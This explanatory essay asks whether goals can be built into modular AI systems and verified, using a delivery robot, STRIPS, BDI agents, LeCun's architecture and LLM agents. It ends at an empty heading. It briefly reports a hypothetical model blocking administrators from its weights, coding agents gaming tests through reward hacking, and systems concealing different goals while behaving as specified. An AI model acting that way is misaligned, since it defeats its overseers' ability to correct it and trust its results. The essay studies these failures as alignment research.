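# Whether goals can be built into modular AI systems, and how that could be verified

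## What do "goal", "module" and "verify" mean here?

Some AI systems have a separate part that specifies the system's purpose. For example, the designers of a delivery robot might write a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation the robot might bring about, with lower numbers for better situations. Late parcels raise the number, and collisions raise it more. The rest of the robot is designed to keep that number low. Researchers disagree about how far such a part determines what the whole system does, and about what evidence would show it. They disagree partly because people use "goal", "module" and "verify" in several senses each.

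The delivery robot is a stock example in AI teaching. *Prototypical Applications*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info, describes one that carries parcels, drinks and dishes between laboratories and offices, in a building with locked rooms and a stairway that could damage it. The robot's inputs include prior knowledge (such as a map), goals (what to deliver and when), preferences (such as how to trade speed against safety), and readings from cameras, sonar and touch sensors. Its outputs are motor commands.

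A modular version of this robot has four parts. Perception turns the sensor readings into an estimate of where things are. A world model predicts the results of an action. A planner searches possible sequences of actions, and the cost function scores the situation each sequence is predicted to lead to. *Planning with Certainty*, the planning chapter of the same textbook (artint.info), similarly starts with goals, a model of the environment and a model of the agent's actions. Each action has a precondition (the robot has to be near a parcel to pick it up) and an effect, which is the resulting state.

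Suppose the penalty is one point per minute of travel plus 50 points per collision with a person. The route through the lobby takes 4 minutes with a 2% chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 4 + 0.02 × 50 = 5. The back corridor takes 6 minutes with a 0.1% chance, so its expected penalty is 6.05, and the planner picks the lobby. If the designers raise the collision penalty to 200, the lobby scores 8 and the corridor 6.2, so the robot takes the corridor, with no change to the planner or the world model. The attraction of keeping the goal separate, as Yann LeCun's proposed architecture and the older belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs also do, is that designers can change it without changing the other parts.

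### Goals, intentions and self-preservation

In everyday use, a goal is an outcome that someone is trying to bring about. We can see that they are trying when something gets in the way. If the usual door is locked, a robot with the goal of delivering a parcel finds another route, while a robot that replays a recorded list of wheel turns drives into the door. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome in this way. A robot can be quite goal-directed and still fail to deliver the parcel when the lift is broken.

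Many goals are instrumental, meaning they matter only as steps towards other goals. The robot fetches a key because the room is locked, and it would have no use for the key if the door were open.

An intention is narrower than a goal, and it also differs from a wish. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intention, "choice with commitment", and points out that people often intend things they do not want to do, such as exercise. Someone who intends an outcome has to find a way to reach it and has a reason to reject plans that would interfere. Intention also distinguishes an agent's purpose from the side effects of its actions. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The lecture notes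 *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* conclude that the difference between the intentional and the unintentional act lies in the man's beliefs and desires. Likewise, the robot that crosses the lobby to be on time, and leaves wet tracks on the carpet, did not choose that route in order to leave tracks.

Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system running and unaltered, such as avoiding damage, staying charged and, in the extreme case, stopping people from switching it off. The robot could acquire it in two ways. Its designers could add a term to the cost function that penalises falls and flat batteries. Or they could add no such term, and the planner would still avoid the stairs because damage would delay every delivery. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a software case in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where a language model blocks administrators from accessing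 its weights, the numbers in its network that determine what it does.

### Policies, rewards and training

Many systems have a policy instead of a planner. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The rule is often a neural network, and training automatically adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from a reward function, which is the designers' rule for scoring behaviour, such as 10 points per delivered parcel. After training, the policy can run without the reward function, so the finished robot need not contain anything that computes the reward.

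A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else. So the claim that a robot maximises a utility function is informative only if the function is simple enough to predict something the observer has not already seen.

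An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop by a program that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The model writes an action as text, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The designers usually state the goal in a sentence in the instructions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told such an agent to reach a goal square in a small maze, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the square in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. They conjecture that the instruction competes with an association from training, since keys in games usually mean progress. If they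 are right, the stated goal is only one of the things that steer the agent.

### What counts as a module

A module is a part of a system with a defined interface, which people can build, replace or inspect separately. If the robot's cost function is hand-written code, it fits this definition exactly, because a programmer can read it, change one number and know what has changed.

A separately trained network fits the definition of a module less well, because nobody can work out what rule it follows by reading its weights. For example, engineers might train the perception part on labelled photographs and then connect it to the planner. This part has a clear interface, since it takes in images and outputs object positions, and the engineers can swap it for a better one, but its rule is still unreadable. A cost function can have the same problem if the designers train a network to predict how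 people would rate the robot's behaviour instead of writing the formula themselves.

Researchers also use "module" or "component" for a region that they found inside a single trained network and that no designer put there. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for such a region in a language model writing short programs of two to four steps, such as one that checks a list of words for palindromes. They searched among the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and identified 122 of them as "goal heads". When they copied the output of these heads from a run in Python into a run in C++, the model wrote C++ code for the copied step up to 96% of the time. Yet when they cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model performed the steps nearly as well as before, evidently because other heads took over. Its performance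 fell sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. Such a region is a module in a weak sense, since researchers can read from it and write to it but cannot cleanly disconnect it.

### Specified, represented and pursued goals

The specified goal is what the designers wrote down as a cost, reward, rule or instruction. A represented goal is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and helps rate situations or choose actions. The pursued goal is the outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, even when circumstances change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws nearly the same distinction with the terms base objective, mesa-objective and behavioral objective. "Mesa-objective" is narrower than "represented goal" because it covers only trained systems that themselves search for the best option.

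In a delivery robot that works as planned, all three are on-time delivery. They differed in CoinRun, a video game that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used as a test bed. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

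Their training method produces an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall or just heading right, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going all 114 times it got there. The specified goal was the coin, the goal represented in the critic was a place at the wall, and the pursued goal was to move right.

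This case is an imperfect model for the delivery robot. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose its moves during play, whereas a planner evaluates its cost function before every action. A planner's behavior is therefore probably tied more closely to its cost function than the actor's is to the critic, though how much more closely depends on the other parts of the system.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the specified one. It can arise because "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same points as long as the coin lies at the right-hand end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for all cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. More varied training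 helps. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But to add the right variation, the designers have to know which two goals they need to distinguish.

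### Prediction or cause

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties having a goal to prediction. An observer can predict a machine's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. For example, an observer might reason that the robot wants to get the parcel to room 12 and believes the lift is out of order, so it will take the ramp. If this kind of reasoning predicts the robot well, and better than the alternatives an observer could manage, then on Dennett's view the robot has the goal, whatever goes on inside it. He held that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that one can discern them only by adopting this predictive strategy. Similarly, in artint.info's *Agents*, whether an agent has preferences is "a modeling assumption that may, or may not, be appropriate". *Can AI systems have free will?*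 (2026) defends the weaker claim that the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

Davidson argued that an action is intentional if it was caused in the right way by a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man wants light and believes the switch will provide it, and this desire and belief together cause him to flip the switch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's work laid the ground for the standard theory of action. Applied to machines, this view means that a robot has the goal of delivering a parcel only if some internal state that represents the delivery causes the robot's driving.

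AI researchers in particular have pressed the further question of whether that state could be found in a particular place. Rajcic and Søgaard place attempts to read goals off a model's internal states closer to Davidson's tradition than to Dennett's. These labels are rough, since Arghal and colleagues cite both Dennett and a later paper by Davidson for the predictive value of attributing goals.

The views lead to different conclusions about two robots that behave alike in every test, one with a planner and a cost function, the other with a vast table of memorised responses. On the predictive view, both have the goal for as long as it correctly predicts what they do, which can be tested further by changing the building. On the causal view, the robot with the table may have no goal, and a researcher would find out by altering the internal state suspected of being the goal.

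Both views are hard to apply to language models. An observer can assume that an animal has a few basic drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting, mating) and infer its beliefs from its actions. There is no such agreed list for language models, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, so the observer has to guess at beliefs and drives together. On the causal view, the difficulty is deciding which internal states count as goals. Sen Sharma and colleagues require a goal to form before the action, be achievable by different means, and persist during the action. The state they found in the goal heads lasts while the model writes a step, but their experiments suggest that the model keeps recomputing it by rereading the task. The model has a goal if the content only needs to be explicitly present whenever it causes behaviour but, as they concede, not if a goal must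 be a single state held throughout.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always draw finer distinctions between possible goals. This is a real difficulty for a general theory but a smaller one for an engineer, who usually needs to rule out only particular alternatives. For example, an engineer can swap the parcels and watch what a robot does to learn whether its goal is a particular parcel or any parcel.

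### What there is to verify

"We have verified the robot's goal" can mean that the specification, the formula for the goal, expresses what people want. This cannot be proved mathematically, because it requires comparing the formula with wishes that nobody has written down in full. For example, with a penalty of 50 points per collision, the robot accepts an extra 1.9 percentage points of risk of hitting someone to save two minutes. The office manager may be appalled by that choice even though the arithmetic is correct.

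Verifying a goal can also mean checking that the module's cost function computes what the specification says. If the module is a short program and the specification is precise, engineers can test this thoroughly and sometimes prove it. If the module is a network trained on people's ratings, they can compare its outputs with examples but have no complete rule to check it against.

It can also be a claim that the whole system, meaning the robot with its perception, world model and planner or policy, pursues the specified goal, even in buildings it has never seen. CoinRun easily passes the other two checks, because the designers wanted the coin and 10 points for a coin is hard to compute wrongly, but it fails this one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where the agent competently does something else and scores badly, from a badly specified reward, where it scores well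 while doing something its designers did not want.

A claim about the whole system covers situations that no one has tested. One response is to try to predict how the system will behave in them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs agents from over 100 different training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each, and measures how well their training history predicts what they pursue there. Good behaviour in a test also doesn't establish what a system's goal is because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system with a different internal goal could behave exactly as specified for as long as that was useful to it.

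## How do designers build a goal in as a separate module?

Designers have stored goals as logical formulas, lists of commitments, cost functions and English sentences. These designs differ in where the goal is stored, which part of the system uses it, and what a person has to edit to change it. We can compare them using the example of a robot that has to take a parcel to room 12. It can use the corridor, which takes 10 moves and has a 2% risk of damaging the robot, or the stairs, which take 6 moves and have a 10% risk.

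### STRIPS: a formula and a search

In classical planning, the goal is a logical formula, and the planner searches for actions that would make it true. The best-known early planner is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Their group at the Stanford Research Institute used it on a robot named Shakey. STRIPS starts from a list of facts that are currently true, a list of operators (the actions available to the robot) and the goal formula. Each operator has preconditions, an "add list" of facts it makes true and a "delete list" of facts it makes false. For example, the operator for putting a parcel down in room 12 requires the robot to be in room 12 and holding the parcel. It adds the fact that the parcel is in room 12 and deletes the fact that the robot is holding it.

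STRIPS finds a plan by means-ends analysis, a method from the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. The program checks which part of the goal formula does not hold yet and looks for an operator whose add list contains it. The parcel is not yet in room 12, so the program chooses the operator for putting it down there. That operator requires the robot to be in room 12 and holding the parcel. Neither condition holds yet, so both become subgoals. To hold the parcel, the robot has to pick it up in the mailroom, so it has to go there first. The search continues until it reaches operators that the robot can carry out immediately. The subgoals are instrumental goals, since the program derives them from the goal formula and would derive different ones from a different formula.

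To change the goal, a person replaces "room 12" with "room 14" and runs the same search with the same operators. The Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers have used since 1998 to exchange planning problems, puts the goal and the actions in separate files.

But the formula is a crude way to express what people want. "The parcel is in room 12" is true at the end of both routes, so it doesn't favour the corridor, and a search that tries short plans first will return the stairs. Adding "and the robot is undamaged" to the goal doesn't help much. A STRIPS operator has one definite outcome, so designers would have to write that the stairs either always damage the robot or never do. Later planners added action costs and probabilities for this reason.

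### BDI agents: a list of commitments

Buildings change while a robot drives through them, and replanning after every change takes time. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach deals with this by borrowing an account of human planning from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want to spend the afternoon at the pool but also want to spend it at the library. Once she intends to go to the library, she has settled the question and stops considering the pool. On Bratman's account, people need such commitments because they have too little time and attention to reconsider everything constantly.

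Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), set out how a program could work this way. The agent keeps separate data structures for its beliefs (its picture of the situation), its desires (goals it could adopt) and its intentions (plans it has committed to). Programmers also give it a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition for when it applies, and a list of steps. An interpreter then runs a cycle:

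1. It takes in new events, such as a delivery request or a sensor reading, and updates the beliefs.
2. It looks up the plans whose trigger and condition match. These are the options.
3. It selects among the options and adds the selected ones to the intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention.
5. It drops any intention that has succeeded or that the beliefs now rule out.

Suppose the library has two plans for deliveries to room 12, one using the corridor and one using the stairs. The robot adopts the corridor plan and doesn't compare the routes again at every step. If a cleaner has blocked the corridor, the plan fails, and the interpreter can try the stairs plan for the same goal. The programmers decide how readily the robot reconsiders its plan. In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff tested different settings in a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared. Agents that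 rarely reconsidered did better when the grid changed slowly, and agents that often reconsidered did better when it changed fast.

The goal is easy to find in a BDI program, because a person can read the list of intentions while the robot is running and can add or delete an entry. This explicitness also helps logicians prove things about such programs. But an intention's label may not match what the robot will do. STRIPS uses its own model of the actions to check that the plan would put the parcel in room 12. A standard BDI interpreter doesn't check this and relies on the programmer to have filed the right steps under the right trigger. If the programmer filed steps that lead to room 21, the robot would carry the parcel there under an intention labelled "deliver to room 12".

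### Planners with a cost function: the two routes in numbers

A cost function can express the comparison between routes that a STRIPS formula leaves out. Let the cost of a route be

$$\text{cost} = \text{steps} + w \times \text{risk}$$

where $w$ is the number of extra steps that the designers would accept to avoid one certain case of damage. At $w = 20$, the stairs cost 6 + 20 × 0.10 = 8 and the corridor costs 10 + 20 × 0.02 = 10.4, so the planner picks the stairs. At $w = 100$, the stairs cost 16 and the corridor 12, so it picks the corridor. The choice flips where 6 + 0.10$w$ = 10 + 0.02$w$, which is at $w = 50$, when both routes cost 11.

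The goal is now a formula with a number in it. The planner uses the formula to score each predicted route, and a person can change the goal by editing the number. The number is hard to recover from behaviour, because robots with $w = 60$ and $w = 6{,}000$ both take the corridor and would choose different routes only if someone changed the building. If the corridor were one step longer, with the same risk, the robot with $w = 60$ would switch to the stairs, whereas the robot with $w = 6{,}000$ would still take the corridor even if it were 485 steps long.

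### LeCun's architecture

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building general-purpose agents around a planner of this kind. He says that almost all of the paper's ideas predate it. LeCun compares several ways to specify what an agent does. Designers can program each behaviour, train the agent to copy an expert, infer an objective from what experts do, or write an objective themselves and let the agent find actions that satisfy it. He argues that writing an objective takes much less engineering than programming each behaviour and is more robust, because a preprogrammed behaviour may stop working when conditions change.

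Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the architecture's six modules in plain language. Perception and the world model do the same jobs as in the delivery robot. The actor is the planner, and a short-term memory records states and their costs. The cost module holds the goal, and the configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

The cost module outputs a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort. It has two parts. The intrinsic cost follows fixed, untrained rules and scores how bad a state is right now. The critic is a trained network that predicts how high the intrinsic cost will be later. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

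$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Here $s$ is a current or predicted state, the $IC_i$ are the intrinsic terms, the $TC_j$ are the critic's trained terms, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights. For the delivery robot, one intrinsic term could add a point for every step and another a point for damage, with weights of 1 and $w$. LeCun's suggestions for a robot include terms for low energy reserves and excessive force on its body, as well as drives such as curiosity and enjoying human company.

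#### How the agent chooses an action

In what LeCun calls Mode 2, the agent plans:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total down, and goes back to the prediction step until it has found a cheap one.
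6. The agent carries out only the first action or two, observes the result and starts again.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which would let the actor calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost and adjust the actions accordingly. This works poorly for a choice between two separate routes, where the actor would have to search through the options instead.

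The future is uncertain, so the actor may run the world model several times and get different predictions, and its choice depends on how it combines them. At $w = 20$, the stairs cost 6 if all goes well and 26 if the robot gets damaged, while the corridor costs 10 or 30. The stairs have the lower average cost, as before. But LeCun also allows the actor to minimise a combination of the average and the variance, to reduce risk. The variance is 36 for the stairs and 7.84 for the corridor. If the actor adds a tenth of the variance to the average, the stairs cost 11.6 and the corridor about 11.2, so it chooses the corridor. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) mentions planning for the worst case as another option. Damage is possible on both routes, so the worst cases cost 6 + $w$ and 10 + $w$, and the robot would take the stairs however large $w$ is. The robot's attitude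 to risk, which people would call part of its goal, is therefore in the actor and not in the cost module.

For long tasks, LeCun's architecture stacks several planners. His example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris, and the first step in its plan is to get to the airport. The level below then minimises the distance to the airport, and its plan is to go down to the street and get a taxi. The architecture produces instrumental goals in this way, much as STRIPS derives subgoals from preconditions.

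#### How the critic learns

Planning far ahead is slow, so the critic learns to estimate later costs from the present state. The memory stores each state together with its time and its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version of training, the critic looks up a past state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost some time $\delta$ later, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

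Suppose one climb in ten damages the robot, with $w = 20$. Predicting the average minimizes the squared error, so the critic learns to predict a damage cost of 2 for the foot of the stairs. If the designers later raise $w$ to 100, the right prediction is 10, but the critic will keep predicting 2 until it has learned from new examples or someone adjusts it. A change to the intrinsic cost therefore doesn't take full effect at once.

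#### What is fixed and what can change

LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to both learning and outside modification, because otherwise the agent's behaviour might drift in a bad direction. In the 2024 lecture, he separates a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. In his diagrams, the task cost applies to the final state, and the guardrail costs apply to every state on the way. This matters for a delivery robot, because a cost based only on the parcel's final location would not count anything the robot knocked over on the way.

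The planner still weighs a guardrail in this form against other costs. At $w = 100$, the robot avoids the stairs when the corridor takes 10 steps, but it would use the stairs if the corridor took 15. For a strict ban, the designers have to make the weight enormous or have the actor reject any plan that breaks the rule.

The weights are also less fixed than the terms, because the configurator sets them so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If it lowered $w$ from 100 to 20 for an urgent delivery, the robot would switch from the corridor to the stairs, even though the rule for scoring damage was the same. LeCun suggests that the configurator should adjust the intrinsic cost only through simple weights, since more complex adjustments could make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. This restriction helps, but the configurator could still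 set a simple weight close to zero. A guardrail that can't be switched off would need a fixed weight, or at least a minimum.

*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a forum post, calls the configurator the only way for people to change the agent's motivations. That seems right for a running agent if the intrinsic cost is immutable, but changing the agent's motivations would then depend heavily on the part of the proposal that LeCun has specified least. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes his treatment of the intrinsic cost.

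The forum post does credit the design with two advantages. If the agent plans explicitly, each action can be clearly explained by the agent's prediction that it would lead to a low-cost state. People could also check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out. Both benefits depend on each module doing only its own job. The post warns that a world model or configurator might learn its own policies if engineers train the modules together.

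#### Acting without the cost module

LeCun's agent doesn't always plan, because planning ties up its only world model and so limits it to planning one complex task at a time. In Mode 1, a policy network maps the estimated state to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this network by planning in Mode 2 and then adjusting the network to imitate the planned actions. A robot that practised with $w = 20$ would learn to head for the stairs. Raising $w$ to 100 would change its plans immediately, but its Mode 1 actions would stay the same until it retrained the policy network or the configurator adjusted it.

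This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's more recent description of such systems. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he told Newsweek that one can give them goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". In Mode 2, the actor does by construction search for actions with a low predicted cost, but accomplishing the goal also requires good predictions and a successful search. In Mode 1, the actor is linked to the cost only through past training, and that kind of link failed in CoinRun.

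### What AMI Labs has and has not shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research results at that point. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the press not to expect quick revenue. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, he says the project "starts with fundamental research".

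The closest thing to a result at the time was VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI had published in December 2025. JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), LeCun's design for the world model, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeMagIT reports that VL-JEPA has 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and performs about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models on visual understanding, with almost three times fewer decoding operations. The gain is in the efficiency of perception and prediction, and the result doesn't test whether an agent with an intrinsic cost does what the cost specifies.

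In late May 2026, researchers close to LeCun released further preprints. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says that the preprints supported the aim of the JEPA approach but found current models brittle, and it doesn't present the preprints as AMI's own work. By September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said on a conference panel that the company was still in a "research and building phase". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that AMI would not discuss its product plans and had explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

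AMI has shown that investors will fund the idea and that people on its team can build competitive JEPA-type models. None of these reports describes a working agent with a configurator, an intrinsic cost and guardrail terms, so the claim that such an agent would be controllable by design rests on the argument for the architecture. Model-predictive control has a long record in engineering, but mostly in settings where engineers can write down the relevant states and costs. LeCun's proposal needs it to work with abstract states that a network has learned from video.

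### LLM agents: a sentence in the prompt

For an LLM agent, designers can write the goal in ordinary rather than formal language, such as "Take the parcel to room 12 and avoid damage to yourself." The program around the model includes this sentence in the prompt, the text that the model receives, each time it requests the next action. The model processes the sentence together with the rest of the prompt, such as notes from earlier steps and results from tools. A person can change the goal by editing the sentence.

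A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text, and it acts roughly as folk psychology would predict for someone with those goals and beliefs. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this design makes AI systems easier to align with what people want. In their view, designers can state a goal in words instead of capturing it in a reward function, which is easy to get wrong. Designers also don't have to instil the goal through training, which risks goal misgeneralisation. They add that people can read the agent's plans to find out what it is doing.

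One of the main examples is a simulated town of 25 language agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent had a written description and a growing file of memories, and it wrote itself a plan for the day. The researchers gave one agent, a café owner named Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, they passed the news on, and five of the twelve agents she had invited turned up. An observer could follow all this by reading the text files. But four of the seven that stayed away had expressed interest in the party and never put it in their plans for the day. Readable text is useful evidence about what an agent will do, but an observer who relied on an agent's stated interest and overlooked its plan could predict the wrong behavior.

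I think the legibility argument is strongest as a comparison. A reader can learn far more from a sentence than from the weights of a policy network, and designers can correct the sentence in seconds. But the sentence doesn't show how the network will act on it. "Avoid damage" contains no $w$, so how many extra steps the robot takes to avoid an 8-point increase in risk depends on associations the network formed in training. Arghal and colleagues' maze agent, which kept picking up a useless key, suggests that such associations can compete with even a clear instruction.

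Designers could write the formula into the prompt and set $w$ to 100. The model may well work out that the corridor costs 12 and the stairs 16, and write this down where people can check it, but nothing in the program ensures that it then enters the corridor. To ensure that, the designers would have to calculate the costs in ordinary code and have the code pick the route, which would put the goal back in a cost function.

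### In what sense the goal is built in

All four designs contain a specified goal that people can find and edit, but they differ in how strongly that goal is connected to the process that selects actions. Any plan that a STRIPS planner returns achieves the goal formula according to the planner's model. A cost-minimising planner returns the route with the lowest predicted cost if it searches properly, and anyone can calculate that it will switch routes at $w = 50$. In a BDI agent, the connection runs through plans that programmers wrote by hand. In an LLM agent, it runs through a trained network, and people have to find out by experiment how strong it is.

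Even the strongest of these connections affects only which plan the system chooses, given its own description of the world. Setting $w$ to 100 fixes how the planner ranks a route with a 2% risk against one with a 10% risk, but it does not determine whether those percentages are right, whether the sensors can recognise damage, or whether the robot will plan before it reaches the stairs.

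## Does the goal module decide what the whole system pursues?

A robot can do something its designers didn't want even when its cost function works exactly as written. The cost function may omit something the designers care about, or use learned variables that don't track what they had in mind. The planner may rely on a wrong prediction. A trained policy may also have learned behaviors that no formula corrects once the robot is running.

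### What the specification leaves out

Suppose the corridor to room 12 has a fire door, and closing it takes the robot two extra steps. The cost function counts steps and damage but not whether doors are closed. At $w = 100$, the corridor route has a cost of 12 if the robot leaves the door open and 14 if it closes it, so the planner always leaves it open. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases like this, where a system scores well on the written measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. A better planner can make the problem worse because it searches more plans and so finds more shortcuts like this one.

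Designers can add a term for doors once someone notices it's missing, but ruling out all such gaps is hard. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost any proxy (a measure that stands in for the true goal) can go up while the true outcome gets worse. The proof doesn't show that a particular planner will find a way to do this.

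Coding agents do find ways to satisfy a proxy without achieving the goal. A common proxy for "write a correct program" is "pass these tests", and an agent can pass by writing code that recognises the tests. *SpecBench* cites Thaman's 2026 finding that reinforcement learning after a model's initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites Khalifa and colleagues, who found that cheating in just 1% of the fine-tuning examples primed a model for severe hacking in later reinforcement learning.

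One remedy is to score the intermediate steps of an agent's reasoning as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in LLM agents, reports that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step on its own. That evidence doesn't show that such scoring would catch an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task, where every step may look reasonable.

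### Costs written over learned variables

To penalise a system for coming within a metre of a person, its designers need a variable that tracks this distance. In LeCun's architecture, the cost module takes in states from perception and the world model as lists of numbers. Nobody labels these numbers during training, so the designers have to find out which, if any, tracks the distance.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when a network's numbers match the real quantities. LeJEPA is a method for training JEPA-type encoders, the networks that turn images into such numbers. Let $z$ be the real quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and let $h(z)$ be the numbers that the encoder computes from an image of them. Training uses pairs of related views, such as two nearby frames of a video, with real quantities $z$ and $z'$. It minimises

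$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z) \rVert^2$$

under the condition that $h(z)$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction). Without this condition, the encoder could bring the distance to zero by giving every image the same numbers.

The main theorem assumes that the real quantities are independent of each other, also follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and change between views according to

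$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An encoder that reaches the minimum then satisfies $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The reason is that any curved distortion makes the two views less alike. If a fraction $w_1$ of one of the encoder's numbers (measured by variance) is linear in $z$, a fraction $w_2$ quadratic and so on, its correlation between views is $w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots$ At $\rho = 0.9$, a fully linear number has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half quadratic has only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855.

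Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds where the quantities are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, this guarantee holds only when the quantities are Gaussian. The guarantee weakens gradually if training is imperfect. If the loss is $\delta$ above its minimum and the covariance of the encoder's numbers is off by $\varepsilon$, the mean squared error is at most $D + (\varepsilon + D)^2$, where $D = \delta / (2\rho(1-\rho))$. For example, with $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, $D$ is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.11.

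An agent planning with the learned numbers finds the same best plan as it would with the real quantities, provided that rotation leaves the cost unchanged. The distance between the current state and a goal state works as a cost in practice, because rotating both states doesn't affect it. But rotation does affect a guardrail on a single quantity. Suppose the real quantities are the robot's distance from a person and its speed, and $Q$ is a quarter turn. The first learned number then tracks speed, so a designer who assumed it was distance would penalise the wrong thing. To avoid this, engineers have to work out the rotation from labelled examples and translate the guardrail, which the theorem makes fairly easy.

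#### The robot-arm test

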